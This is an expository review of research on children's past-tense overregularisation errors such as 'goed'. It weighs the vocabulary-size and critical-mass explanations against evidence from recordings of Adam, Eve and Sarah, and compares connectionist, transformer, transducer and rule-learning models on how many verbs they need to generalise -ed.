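A child who has said *went* for months may start to say *goed*. On the association view, the child's growing vocabulary causes this change. A child's first verbs include many irregular ones, because people use those most often, and later verbs are mostly regular. Each regular verb strengthens the connections that produce -ed, and once there are enough of them, -ed spreads to verbs like *go*. On the words-and-rules view, the child has acquired a rule and applies it whenever recall fails, so no particular number of verbs should set off the errors. Yang also ties the rule to vocabulary size, because his limit on exceptions depends on how many verbs the child knows.

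Marcus and colleagues call the association view's explanation the vocabulary balance hypothesis. Its first version had a weakness, because Rumelhart and McClelland's network made its errors only after they had suddenly enlarged its training list from 10 verbs to 420. Children's spurt in word learning usually comes at about eighteen months. That is more than a year too early to explain Adam's and Sarah's errors, though not Eve's, since she made her first recorded error at twenty months.

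### Networks without a sudden jump

Plunkett and Marchman tried to produce the errors without such a jump. Their first networks, described in Plunkett's *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* (1991), learned a fixed list of 500 invented verbs, each three sounds long. Twenty input units represented the verb, and twenty output units represented its past tense, including two for the ending. A hidden layer of twenty more units between them allowed the network to respond to combinations of sounds.

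The verbs belonged to four classes. Some took an ending like -ed, some stayed the same like *hit*, some changed their vowel like *ring*, and some changed completely like *go*. Plunkett and Marchman varied the size of each class and how often each verb appeared per epoch. The networks mastered the *go* class only when it was small and each verb in it appeared more than about 20 times per epoch. In many runs, a network added the regular ending to some of these verbs for a while before getting them right, even though its list of verbs never changed. Because the classes shared the same connections, learning one could disrupt another, and training had to adjust the connections until they produced both the exceptions and the regular forms.

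These results weaken the case that the number of verbs alone triggers the errors. All the networks had 500 verbs, but they made different errors depending on the size of the verb classes and how often each verb was repeated. The networks also don't closely resemble children. Marcus and colleagues object that the networks' accuracy starts far below 100 per cent and then rises with small dips, whereas Adam and Sarah produced hundreds of correct irregular forms before their first recorded errors.

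In *From rote learning to system building* (1993), Plunkett and Marchman trained a neural network on a small set of verbs, added more a little at a time, and tested it at successive points on both the training verbs and new ones. At first the network learned verbs by rote. As the set grew, it began to treat verbs systematically and became prone to errors on irregular ones. The timing of this shift depended on how many regular and irregular verbs were in the set and on the irregular verbs' sound patterns.

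Marchman and Bates (1994), in *Continuity in lexical and morphological development*, explain that adding verbs has little effect on how the network treats other verbs until the vocabulary passes a certain size, which they call a critical mass. After that, adding verbs changes how the network handles both new verbs and verbs it has already learned.

A gradually growing vocabulary can have a sudden effect because an output unit switches on only when its input passes a threshold. For some time, learning regular verbs can strengthen the links to the unit for a final d without changing the network's answers. A few more regular verbs can then make the network add a d to many verbs at once. Plunkett (1996), in *Development in a Connectionist Framework*, concludes more generally that "new behaviour need not mean new mechanisms".

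The critical mass need not be the same number of verbs for every learner, because it can depend on which irregular verbs they know. Marcus and colleagues give an example in which a child knows six regular verbs and six irregular ones, each with its own pattern of change. Later the child knows twelve of each. Half the verbs are still regular, but -ed now has twelve verbs supporting it and each irregular pattern still has only one, so errors should become more likely. If the new irregular verbs follow the old patterns instead, as *spring* follows *sing*, those patterns gain support too and errors need not increase.

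The growing network behaved less like a child than it first seemed to. Commenting on a 1990 version of the work, Marcus and colleagues note that the network never overregularised the verbs it learned early, only those added later. Children do make errors on verbs they have already used correctly. Sarah had already used 15 of her 26 overregularised verbs correctly, Eve 3 of her 9, and Adam most of his.

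Marcus made further objections in *The acquisition of the English past tense in children* (1995), which compares the network with Adam. The network's accuracy fell only after an abrupt change in how Plunkett and Marchman trained it. It also overregularised verbs like *hit* more often than verbs like *ring*, whereas children do the opposite. It gave verbs incorrect irregular pasts, an error children very rarely make, more often than it overregularised them. The 1986 network did better on the last two points, despite having no hidden layer.

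The objection about training matters most to the idea of a critical mass. If the errors begin because the training changes, the network isn't evidence that reaching a certain number of verbs is enough to cause them. The other two objections concern which errors the network makes, so they count against it as a model of children but not against the general idea of a threshold.

### A network that grows while its verbs stay the same

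Westermann (1998), in *Emergent Modularity and U-Shaped Learning in a Constructivist Neural Network*, suggested that the child changes while the language around the child stays much the same. He tested this with a network that added hidden units as it learned from a fixed list of 8,000 tokens. The list contained 1,066 English verbs, 123 of them irregular, and repeated the more frequent verbs more often.

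The network chose one of 23 ways of forming the past tense, one regular and 22 irregular, instead of spelling out the word. It used both direct connections from input to output, which responded to a verb's sounds, and a hidden layer, whose units responded to particular regions of the space of possible verbs. The hidden layer started with two units, each covering about half of all verbs. Whenever learning stalled, the program shrank the region that caused the most errors and put a new unit beside it. For example, *hear* and *fear* start out in the same region but form their past tenses differently, so the network eventually separates them. *Look* and *cook* can share a unit because both take -ed.

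By the end of training, the network had 397 hidden units and got 99.6 per cent of its regular verbs and 97.6 per cent of its irregular ones right. Earlier, it had got many irregular verbs right, including *saw*, *told* and *rang*, then overregularised them, and then got them right again. According to Westermann, the direct connections handled these verbs at first, but the growing hidden layer took them over while its regions were still too large to separate them from regular verbs.

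Tests without the hidden layer support this explanation. Early in training, removing it made little difference, and the network still got about 60 per cent of irregular verbs right. At the end of training, removing it reduced the score on irregular verbs to 16 per cent, while the score on regular verbs stayed at 97 per cent. So the irregular verbs had moved to the route through the hidden layer.

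As expected, the network also made fewer errors on irregular verbs that were frequent or that sounded alike and formed their past tenses in the same way. It overregularised the ten most frequent irregular verbs 0.16 per cent of the time and the ten least frequent 37.7 per cent. It made errors on *ring*, *spring* and *sing* 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 7.3 per cent for *hang*, *slide* and *bear*, which were about as frequent but don't share a pattern with one another.

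Growth in the learner can therefore produce these errors without any growth in vocabulary. The overall timing is less convincing, because the network's overregularisation rate was highest very early in training, at 25 per cent, and fell to 2.4 per cent by the end, whereas Adam and Sarah began with long runs of correct forms. Regular verbs also made up 57 per cent of the tokens in the network's training list, compared with about a quarter of the verb tokens in the speech of the adults around Adam, Eve and Sarah.

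### Testing the explanation on three children

Marcus and colleagues tested the vocabulary explanation on the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah. Since transcripts don't show when a child learns from hearing a past tense, they used three indirect measures: the verb tokens in adults' speech to the child, the child's own verb tokens, and the different verbs the child had used so far.

Rumelhart and McClelland's network started to recover from its errors almost immediately, even though its training list remained 80 per cent regular. A large share of regular verbs is therefore not enough to sustain the errors, which occur because the network has not yet adjusted to an influx of regular verbs. If children learn in the same way, their errors should be most frequent just after the number or share of regular verbs they know has risen quickly.

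The table compares the months before each child's first recorded error with the months from that error onwards.

| Measure | Adam, before | Adam, after | Eve, before | Eve, after | Sarah, before | Sarah, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular share of adults' verb tokens | 26% | 26% | 26% | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Regular share of the child's verb tokens | 36% | 32% | 49% | 27% | 24% | 28% |
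| New regular verbs per month | 11.6 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Monthly rise in the regular share of the child's different verbs, in percentage points | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The share of regular verbs in the adults' speech hardly changed. Children go on learning regular verbs, but in conversation words like *understand* and *misbehave* mostly replace other regular verbs, while *go*, *come* and *get* stay just as common. Month by month, the correlation between changes in the regular share of the adults' tokens and the child's error rate was −0.43 for Adam, −0.35 for Eve and 0.04 for Sarah. For the children's own tokens, the figures were 0.01, −0.28 and −0.09. The vocabulary explanation predicts clearly positive correlations, so these results are good evidence that errors don't follow an influx of regular verb tokens.

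The results for different verbs are harder to interpret, because a cumulative count grows more slowly over time even if the rate of learning stays the same. Suppose a child always knows 500 verbs and uses a random 50 of them in each month's recordings. The count would be 50 after one month, 95 after two, about 136 after three and about 172 after four. The child would seem to be learning fewer new verbs each month, even though their vocabulary hadn't changed.

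Marcus and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the refined estimate, which biostatisticians had developed for counting animals. It avoids this slowdown because it is based on how many verbs recur between recordings. In the same example, 5 of the 50 verbs in the second month would also have appeared in the first. That suggests each month's sample contains a tenth of the child's verbs, which gives the correct total of 500.

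By this method, Adam gained about 9 regular verbs per two-and-a-half-month interval before his first error and 10 afterwards. The regular share of his vocabulary grew faster once the errors had begun, as the vocabulary explanation predicts. But its correlation with his error rate was only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Sarah gained about 42 regular verbs per interval before her first error and no more than about 10 afterwards. The correlations for both Sarah and Eve were negative.

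Marcus and colleagues conclude that vocabulary growth doesn't cause the errors. Their tests count against the idea that errors increase whenever a child learns many new regular verbs, but they are a weaker test of the idea that errors begin once the vocabulary reaches a critical mass. If that idea is right, we would expect vocabulary to grow fastest before the first error, as Sarah's did, and the errors could then continue for years while growth slowed.

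A better test of critical mass is whether children reach the same vocabulary size before they start making errors. By the refined method's estimate, Adam knew about 136 regular and 82 irregular verbs just before his first error, and Sarah knew about 124 and 69. These totals are fairly close. Eve's recordings began too late for an estimate before her first error, but seven months after that error she still knew only about 106 regular and 78 irregular verbs. She must have known fewer when she made the error, probably far fewer, since the number of regular verbs she had used on tape rose from 34 to 124 over those months.

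So Eve made these errors with a smaller vocabulary than Adam or Sarah had when they began. The share of regular verbs in her vocabulary doesn't easily explain this, because even at the end only 58 per cent of her estimated verbs were regular, compared with 62 per cent for Adam and 64 per cent for Sarah before their first errors. The estimates are rough, but they make it unlikely that every child starts to overregularise at the same number of verbs. There could still be a threshold that varies from child to child, but it would be much harder to test.

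### Parents' reports on 1,130 children

Marchman and Bates analysed a much larger sample, using parents' reports on 1,130 English-speaking children aged from sixteen months to two and a half years. The parents had filled in the MacArthur Communicative Development Inventory, a standard questionnaire about young children's language. From their answers, the researchers could compare each child's vocabulary size with the child's use of past tenses.

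The reports confirmed that children use plain verbs and correct irregular forms early on. Marchman and Bates also found that the relationship between overregularisation and vocabulary size supported the critical mass hypothesis. They suggest that similar or even identical mechanisms may control how quickly children learn words and endings.

A survey of this size is much less likely than three sets of recordings to reflect the quirks of one child. Parents also hear far more of their children's speech than a weekly recording captures, so they may notice early errors that the recordings miss. This could matter a good deal for dating the first error, because the oldest children in the survey were several months younger than Adam and Sarah were at their first recorded errors.

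A relationship between vocabulary and errors doesn't show that one causes the other. Marcus and colleagues point out that anything that increases with age, even a child's height, may correlate with overregularisation. Older toddlers know more verbs, but they also speak in longer sentences and less often use a verb's plain form for the past tense. Parents who notice more of their children's words may also notice more of their errors. The survey makes a link between vocabulary and the errors more plausible, but to find evidence that knowing more verbs triggers the errors, researchers would have to follow the same children over time and account for their age and use of plain forms.

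### When children stop leaving verbs bare

Marcus and colleagues found that a better predictor is whether a child has stopped using plain (bare) verbs for past events. Suppose a child knows the -ed rule and recall fails 4 per cent of the time, but the child tries to mark the past only a tenth of the time. The child would then overregularise on only 0.4 per cent of all the occasions that need a past form, too rarely to show up in most recordings. Once the child always tries to mark the past, the rate rises to 4 per cent, with no change in memory or vocabulary.

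Abe's recordings fit this well. At two and a half, he left 40.9 per cent of irregular verbs bare where they needed a past tense, and his overregularisation rate was 2.4 per cent. From the age of three, he left almost none bare, and his overregularisation rate varied between 4.2 and 45 per cent. Among Kuczaj's fourteen other children, those who left more verbs bare also overregularised less, even after Marcus and colleagues allowed for age.

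However, the errors can begin before bare verbs disappear. Abe's first known overregularisation came at two years and five months, and M.Z. overregularised at two and a half, when both children were still leaving many verbs bare. The study of fourteen children also didn't account for vocabulary. A child who stops saying "yesterday I come" has usually learned many more verbs by then, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

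Children also do not suddenly start using -ed when they make their first error. For the reanalysis that McClelland and Patterson cite, Hoeffner had two people read the transcripts of Adam, Eve and Sarah and judge whether each regular verb needed a past tense before they saw which form the child had used. Age predicted the children's use of -ed well, and knowing when a child first overregularised did not reliably improve the prediction for any of the three. This fits poorly with the idea that the first error marks the discovery of a rule, and also with critical mass, if passing the threshold is supposed to change how a child treats verbs in general.

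A child may say "I drop the ball" about a past event one moment and *dropped* the next. One theory of these bare verbs is that the child knows the ending but sometimes leaves it out. Another, by Julie Legate and Charles Yang, is that the child's grammar temporarily allows the bare form for past events. The computer model in *When Children's Production Deviates From Observed Input* (Barak, Harmon and colleagues, 2023) produces both forms without either assumption.

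Their model learns from the verbs in speech to children. It treats the stem, the ending and the tense as separate pieces, but it can store pieces that often occur together, such as -ed and past tense, as a single unit. The more often it has used a unit, the more likely it is to use it again. The probability of reusing a unit is (n − a)/(N + b), where n is the number of times the model has used that unit, N is the number of times it has used any unit of that kind, and a and b are settings that control how readily it stores new ones. If a is 0, b is 1 and N is 99, a unit with 60 earlier uses has a 60 per cent chance of being used again, and one with 6 has a 6 per cent chance.

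This favours bare forms early on, because children hear them constantly. Past meanings are less common, and in English speech to children only about 25 per cent of past-tense uses have -ed. Until the model has firmly linked -ed to the past, it sometimes produces *drop* when the intended meaning is past. It gradually learns to use *dropped* consistently. Like children, it can interpret -ed as a past ending before it can reliably produce it.

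Barak and colleagues compared this model with two others that started with some pieces already joined. One treated -ed and past tense as a single unit, and the other treated *walk* and -ed as one. Neither went through the children's mixed stage, so the result depends on having to learn how endings and tenses go together. There is also some evidence from children, who make more of these errors on verbs that people often use in the bare form.

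The model covers the period before children extend -ed to new verbs, so it doesn't show how *goed* arises. It suggests that children may stop using bare verbs because they have heard enough examples of -ed with a past meaning. If so, the best predictor Marcus and colleagues found would depend on how often children hear these examples as well as on the number of different verbs. Two children who know the same 200 verbs could then start saying *goed* months apart if one has heard those verbs in the past tense much more often.

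## How many verbs a network needs before it adds -ed to new ones

Researchers can control how many verbs a network learns, which they cannot do with a child. They can train one copy of a network on 100 verbs and another on 200, then test both on verbs from neither list. A graph of the scores against the number of training verbs is a learning curve. Kirov and Cotterell's network scored 98.9 per cent on held-out regular verbs after training on about 3,230 verbs, which is one point on such a curve. Adam and Sarah knew about 200 verbs when they began to overregularise, so the comparison with children depends on how well a network scores after training on about that many.

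### Two papers from 1994

In 1991, Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach trained a network on 1,650 English verbs and tested it on only 13 new ones, all irregular. It got nine wrong. They challenged their critics to build a rule-based program that did better, and the computer scientist Charles Ling took up the challenge in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994).

Ling's program learns a separate set of if-then rules for each position in the past tense. For example, if the fourth sound of a verb is k and nothing follows it, the fifth sound of the past tense is t. A short training list won't contain every sound in every position, so when no rule applies, the program either copies the sound from the verb or uses the most common answer, whichever fits more of the training examples. Suppose it has seen only *afford*, *eat*, *launch* and *leave*. Copying the first letter gives the right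 first letter of the past tense for three of the four (*eat* becomes *ate*), while always answering "a" or always answering "l" is right for two. The program therefore copies, and a new verb such as *create* keeps its c.

Ling compared it with a network that followed MacWhinney and Leinbach's design. The network had a fixed row of 18 slots for consonants and vowels, and it had to learn what to do with each sound separately for each slot. A second version had extra links that copied the input straight to the output. Ling trained all of them on between 50 and 1,000 regular verbs from a list of 1,184 and tested them on the rest.

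John Bullinaria, a neural network researcher at Edinburgh, replied within months in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs: Connectionism Fights Back*. His network takes its input through a window 13 symbols wide instead of slots. The window slides along the verb so that each sound is in the middle once, and at each step the network produces the past-tense sound that corresponds to the middle one.

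The network requires a verb and its past tense to have the same number of symbols. Bullinaria put two markers at the end of every verb to make room for the ending, and the network outputs a blank wherever the past tense leaves a space unused. *Black* has four sounds and two markers, and *blacked* has five sounds, so the one blank could go in any of six places. Training compares the network's current answer with all six versions and uses the closest one as the target. With enough verbs, the network learns sensible positions for the blanks.

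The table gives the percentage of held-out regular verbs each learner got right. The last row is estimated by drawing straight lines between the measured points.

| Regular verbs in training | Ling's network | Ling's network with copying links | Ling's rule-learning program | Bullinaria's network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| 100 | 24.9 | 34.6 | 72.9 | 83.6 |
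| 300 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 87.0 | 98.5 |
| 500 | 67.9 | 82.6 | 92.5 | 99.4 |
| 1,000 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Verbs needed for 90 per cent | over 1,000 | about 890 | about 410 | about 190 |

The two papers used different random samples, and Bullinaria's list included some verbs that didn't fit Ling's slots. Ling's figures also come from a single run and Bullinaria's from two. None of this is likely to explain why one network needed more than five times as many verbs as another. Bullinaria's result shows that the number depends on the network's design, and that the thousand or more verbs suggested by Ling's paper are not a requirement for all networks.

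Bullinaria's explanation is that a network with slots has to learn to copy a k in the third slot and a k in the sixth separately. A sliding window brings every k to the same place, so what the network learns from one k applies to all of them. The verbs on the list average 4.95 sounds, so a network with slots should need about five times as many verbs. Ling's network with copying links should therefore do as well on 500 verbs as Bullinaria's does on about 100, and they scored 82.6 and 83.6 per cent respectively. Bullinaria estimates that the older design would need at least 3,000 regular verbs to get every new one right.

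### What irregular verbs do to the curve

These curves overstate how well the networks would do with the verbs a child hears, which include irregular ones. Both researchers also trained on 500 verbs picked at random from the full list, about a tenth of them irregular. Bullinaria's network then got 89.5 per cent of new regular verbs right, ten points lower than when it trained on 500 regular verbs. Ling's program scored 82.4 per cent and Ling's networks about 60. With 1,000 verbs, Bullinaria's network still scored only 92.0 per cent. By the same straight-line estimate, it needs about 600 verbs to reach 90 per cent when some are irregular, compared with 190 when all are regular.

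Bullinaria lists the errors of one network trained on 1,000 verbs. It got 31 of about 350 new regular verbs wrong. It left some unchanged, such as *risk*, and gave others an irregular past, so that *free* became *fred* (like *flee*, *fled*) and *snow* became *snew*. It also made 32 errors on new irregular verbs, 18 of which were ordinary overregularisations such as *swimmed*.

This network had nevertheless learned when to use each of the three pronunciations of -ed. Bullinaria tested it on single sounds followed by the markers, without a verb, and it chose the right ending for every sound that ended a training verb. It went wrong by also applying the irregular patterns too freely. Bullinaria expected a more representative list to fix this, but the small gain from 500 to 1,000 verbs gives little reason to think that more verbs alone would be enough.

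A child's vocabulary is even harder, because well over a third of Adam's and Sarah's verbs were irregular, compared with a tenth of Bullinaria's list. A fair test has to use the verbs that children hear, starting with the common ones.

### Kirov and Cotterell's network on a child's vocabulary

Belth and colleagues ran such a test on Kirov and Cotterell's network and on their own program, which searches for rules with few enough exceptions. They took past tenses from speech addressed to children and trained both on the 100 most frequent verbs, then on the 200 most frequent, and so on up to 1,000. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the verbs, and made small random changes to the frequencies so that the simulated children differed in which rare verbs they knew. The network had the same settings as in 2018 and went through each list 100 times.

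The rule-learning program was statistically significantly more accurate than the network on new verbs at every list size. This counts in its favour as a model of early learning, but it doesn't mean that the network failed to generalise from small lists, since a network can be less accurate than a good rule learner and still add -ed to most new verbs. On German plurals, the program was more accurate only up to 240 nouns. Above that, the two did not differ significantly as long as they knew each noun's gender.

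The accuracy of Belth and colleagues' program also dipped temporarily on the irregular verbs it had trained on. Payne and Kodner, in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, report that the network showed no such regression when its training data grew in this way. This differs from what children do, but the test was unlikely to reveal a dip. Each point on the curve comes from a new network trained for 100 passes through its list, and by the end of training, networks of this kind remember nearly all the irregular verbs they train on. A child who learns new verbs doesn't start again from nothing and rehearse *went* until it is perfect. A closer match would be to keep training the same network while adding verbs, as Plunkett and Marchman did, and to test it before it has mastered each new batch.

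### From 100 to 1,000 verbs

Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, compared more recent designs on small vocabularies. They argue that results on networks conflict partly because researchers choose training data and measure success in different ways. They took their English verbs from speech to children in CHILDES and never trained on more than 1,000. Each larger list contained the smaller ones, as a child's vocabulary at three contains most of the vocabulary at two. They trained the models on four-fifths of each list, fine-tuned them on the rest in a last round of training, and tested them on 554 other verbs.

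Kodner and colleagues chose the verbs in two ways. In uniform sampling, every verb had the same chance of being on the training list. In weighted sampling, a verb's chance depended on how often adults said it to children, so the first lists held mostly common verbs and the test mostly rare ones. Weighted sampling is closer to a child's position, since children hear the common verbs early and have to work out the past tenses of rare ones. The researchers drew five samples of each type to see how much the scores depended on chance.

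They tested four models:

- The character transformer is the newer kind of encoder-decoder network, here working with letters instead of sounds. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes this design as the dominant approach to inflection.
- A neural transducer goes through the verb and chooses an edit at each step, such as copying a letter, deleting it or inserting a new one. To turn *walk* into *walked*, it copies four letters and inserts two. Kodner and colleagues used two versions. One commits to the best edit at each step, and the other keeps four candidate answers open.
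- The fourth model isn't a neural network. It collects the changes it finds in the training pairs, such as adding -ed, and applies the most common one.

The choice of verbs mattered most for the smallest lists.

| Percentage correct on new words | Uniform sampling | Weighted sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four models, English, 100 verbs | 66.3 | 59.5 |
| Transformer, average of three languages, 100 words | 14.8 | 7.4 |
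| Transformer, average of three languages, 300 words | 42.7 | 30.3 |

The other two languages were German and Arabic, where the task was to form noun plurals. The transformer averaged 7.4 per cent across the three languages, so it can't have scored above about 22 per cent on English, even if it got everything wrong in the other two. The four models averaged 59.5 per cent on new English verbs after training on the same 100, so the two transducers and the non-neural program must have averaged between 72 and 79 per cent.

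Some of the other models' errors were in spelling. Kodner and colleagues examined the errors in one of the five samples and ignored misspellings such as *trimed* and *obeid*, where the ending was clearly meant to be -ed. By this count, the better transducer got the past tense wrong for fewer than a tenth of the new verbs at every training size, starting from 100 verbs. With 1,000 verbs, all three neural models got fewer than a tenth wrong.

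This is the best evidence that a network can learn to use -ed from a child-sized vocabulary. The list of 100 verbs is about half as long as Adam's and Sarah's lists when they began to overregularise. If anything, the transducer may generalise too early, since a learner following Yang's Tolerance Principle would not yet have the rule with 100 verbs.

Training size seems to have a stronger effect than Kodner and colleagues suggest. They call the effect weak because its coefficient is 0.02 in a statistical model covering all three languages. If the coefficient means 0.02 percentage points per word, as seems likely from the scores, accuracy rises by 18 points between 100 and 1,000 words, and by considerably more for the transformer. For English, each model's scores typically spanned about five points across the five samples, so a single sample can easily make one design look slightly better than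 another. This variation can't explain the transformer's sharp drop in accuracy at 100 words.

Networks gain less from extra verbs beyond about 1,000. *The Language or the Task Design?*, a set of lecture slides by Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), reports an experiment on all the inflections of English verbs, in which the models trained on either 500 or 2,000 forms. For forms of a kind they had trained on, average accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.0 per cent, so four times as many training forms removed less than a third of the errors.

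These models learned from spelling, while children learn from sound, but this difference is unlikely to change the shape of the curves much. Spelling makes the task easier in one way, because -ed has three pronunciations but is nearly always written the same, and harder in another, because a learner has to know when to double a consonant. According to the slides, English scores in a related experiment were about four points higher with spelling than with phonetic transcription, and the choice made no significant difference across English, Spanish and Swahili.

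### The mix of errors

A network can score above 90 per cent and still make errors unlike children's. With 1,000 verbs, most of the transducers' errors were overregularisations, and the rest were irregular pasts for regular verbs. Fewer than half of the transformer's errors were overregularisations. The others included *twet* for *tweeted* and oddities like *correspood* for *corresponded*. Kodner and colleagues conclude that no model had a human-like mix of errors, because children overregularise far more often than they over-irregularise.

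The mix also changed from one list to the next. The better transducer's error rate rose at 300 verbs, and the extra errors were irregular pasts for regular verbs. This rise therefore differs from the one in children's U-shape, which comes from adding -ed to irregular verbs.

One reason to be careful with this comparison is that the proportions depend on the test. Suppose a test of 550 verbs includes 30 irregular ones, and a network overregularises all 30 while giving an irregular past to only 2 per cent of the others. It would make 30 overregularisation errors and about 10 of the opposite kind, a ratio of only three to one, although it adds -ed to almost every verb. Most of the past tenses that children say are irregular, so they have many more chances to overregularise. Comparing the rate of each error per opportunity would be fairer than comparing shares of all errors.

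Second, held-out verbs can't show a U-shape in the usual sense, because a network that produces *flinged* without having trained on *fling* hasn't forgotten *flung*. The lack of a dip in these tests is therefore weak evidence about whether networks regress, but their frequent over-irregularisation is a real mismatch with children.

The mismatch doesn't affect every network equally. In a public contest in 2022 that used the same kind of data, three neural systems trained on 1,000 English verbs. The training list had six verbs ending in -ing, four of them irregular (*swing*, *sing*, *sling* and *cling*), and the test had eight more. The two systems based on transformers added -ed to all eight, producing forms like *ringed* and *stinged*. The third, a transducer from the same research group as the ones above, added -ed to four and changed the vowel in the others. Eight verbs is a very small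 sample, but on verbs ending in -ing the two transformers were as consistent as Belth and colleagues say children are.

*Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, the 2025 journal version of the 2023 study, adds Kirov and Cotterell's design to the comparison. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) are still unsure whether these networks are suitable models of human learning, although the networks often perform well.

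### Why copying decides the number

Most of a regular past tense form is a copy of the verb. A learner that hasn't learned to copy the verb will get *walked* wrong even if it has learned that the ending is -ed, and most of the networks' errors in Ling's experiments were of this kind. A learning curve therefore partly measures how soon a network learns to copy the verb unchanged.

Ling demonstrated the problem with a small example. In the training data, a gave a, b gave b and c gave c. When tested on a new symbol, d, Ling's program output d. The networks had not learned from the training to repeat whatever symbol they were given, so they usually output a, b or c, and which one varied with their random starting weights. A network sometimes output d, but only when the symbols were points on a single numerical scale.

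The same difference separates the transformer from the transducers. The smallest training set had about 80 verbs, which would contain 400 letters if each verb had five. Nearly all of those letters reappear in the past tense, so a transducer gets close to 400 examples of a single decision, to copy. A transformer has to choose each letter from the whole alphabet, so it gets only about 15 examples per letter on average, and hardly any for q or z. It can learn a general way to copy by using attention, but it has to learn this from the examples, and 80 verbs are evidently too few.

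Researchers can bias a network towards copying a verb's stem, without changing the network's design, by adding made-up words to the real verbs in its training data. For example, they can replace the stem of *walk* and *walked* with random letters to get *prusk* and *prusked*. The training data then contains -ed after many more stems, and the network can't rely on having memorised them. *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2022), by Ling Liu and Mans Hulden, deals with this bias. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), on Spanish verbs, cites their work.

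The contest results suggest that training on artificial words can help a network but doesn't always make up for its design. One of the two transformers in the English contest trained with them and scored 77.3 per cent on new verbs, or 82.0 per cent if minor spelling errors don't count. The other transformer, which could also draw on stored examples, scored 88.7 and 90.7 per cent, and the transducer scored 88.7 and 91.2. In a companion contest covering 33 languages, a different transformer trained with artificial words did nearly as well as the transducer. After training on 700 forms per language, it got 74 per cent of new words right when the grammatical form was familiar, compared with 78 per cent for the transducer. The systems also differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the artificial words.

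A network with copying built in may not be evidence for the association view. Pinker and Prince complained that networks don't represent stems, and an instruction to copy supplies something close to a stem. A defender can answer that copying is not specific to the past tense. A three-year-old has spent two years repeating words and can say *walk* before learning *walked*, so it makes little sense to require a network to learn from past tenses alone how to reproduce a word. This seems right about how many verbs a network needs, but the networks with the best curves are less pure examples of the association view than the one from 1986.

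Bullinaria's network is a partial exception. It has no instruction to copy, so it has to learn from examples that k gives k. The sliding window only ensures that it needs to learn this once, but that was enough for it to outperform Ling's program with 100 or more regular verbs. It still couldn't copy a sound that was absent from its training examples. Bullinaria attributes its lower scores on short lists largely to rare sounds, some of which occur in fewer than one verb in a hundred.

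### Are the shortcomings permanent?

Payne and Kodner think better designs have made networks more accurate but no more like children. In the journal version of their argument, *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection* (2025), they name three weaknesses that today's networks share with the early ones. The networks struggle to generalise when they have seen only a few of each word's forms, over-irregularise, and don't follow children's course of development. Because these weaknesses have persisted through large changes in design, Payne and Kodner suggest they are "innate" to this class of learner.

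The first weakness combines two claims, and only one of them, that networks fail to learn from realistic input, concerns what networks can do. The conference version makes that claim and also points out that training sets have grown from Rumelhart and McClelland's 420 verbs to the 46,000 German nouns of Dankers and colleagues. Payne adds that a child would have to encounter 15,000 or more verbs to match Kirov and Cotterell's 3,500 verbs in every form, and that this is at least 30 times a child's input.

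A network may need fewer verbs than its training set contains. Kirov and Cotterell's main experiment, which used only past tenses, had roughly 16 times as many verbs as Adam or Sarah knew, but later networks have generalised from a small fraction of the verbs in that experiment.

The claim about unseen forms has better support. In the experiment with 500 and 2,000 forms, the slides also report scores for grammatical forms missing from the training data. For Turkish, these averaged 31 per cent with the smaller set and 36 per cent with the larger, compared with 84 and 91 per cent for grammatical forms that were in the training data. Turkish builds its forms from regular pieces, so a learner who knows the pieces should be able to combine them. The models' failure to do this reliably is a serious weakness, but it has little bearing on -ed. English marks the past tense with one ending, and neither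 a child nor a network could guess that ending without encountering any past tenses.

The criticism that networks over-irregularise has held up best. Bullinaria's network does it, as do Kirov and Cotterell's and the transformer and transducers of 2023. Payne and Kodner also cite work by Kyle Gorman and others that found "silly" errors, like *membled*, which Rumelhart and McClelland's network gave as the past tense of *mail*, in 11 of the 12 languages tested. The Spanish studies are consistent with this. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* found, as its title indicates, that transformers apply an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs more widely than people do. But two of the three systems in the English contest regularised every new -ing verb, which suggests that not every network must have this flaw.

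The third criticism, Payne's claim that no network has shown developmental regression, is too sweeping. Westermann's network did regress, on an unchanging list of verbs, though the timing of its errors is a reason to doubt it as a model of a child.

Kodner and colleagues' German results are also evidence against a general failure of neural networks. The transducer acquired the plural endings in roughly the order that children do, and it overused -s for a while at around 300 to 400 nouns, as children are expected to. Kodner and colleagues call these results promising, although the error rate remained much too high. The Arabic results were poor. Children mostly overuse the feminine plural ending, but the transducer often changed the inside of a word when it should have added an ending, or changed it in the wrong way. Because the failure appears in two languages and largely disappears in a third,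 it is more likely to depend on how well a network's design suits a particular pattern than on something common to all networks.

### Which networks need thousands

Networks that learn each position in a word separately do need thousands of verbs. Ling's plain network was still below 90 per cent after 1,000 regular verbs, and Bullinaria's estimate of 3,000 for a perfect score fits the measured part of the curve well. MacWhinney later improved this slot design by lining up the ends of words and giving the past-tense ending its own slots. After training on 1,200 verbs, the network got 91 per cent of new regular ones right, so the number of verbs needed depends on how the words are coded, even among slot networks.

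The plain character transformer needs hundreds of verbs. It is close to useless after 100 words and still wrong more than half the time after 300, but by 1,000 verbs it makes few errors in English. One thousand verbs is more than Adam or Sarah needed, and is about the total number of words known by a three-year-old with a large vocabulary.

Critics most often have Kirov and Cotterell's network in mind, but it is the network with the least evidence about how many verbs it needs. Its best-known results come from training on thousands of verbs, and it does worse than a rule-learning program on any list of up to 1,000. Neither fact shows that it needs thousands of verbs before it adds -ed to most new ones.

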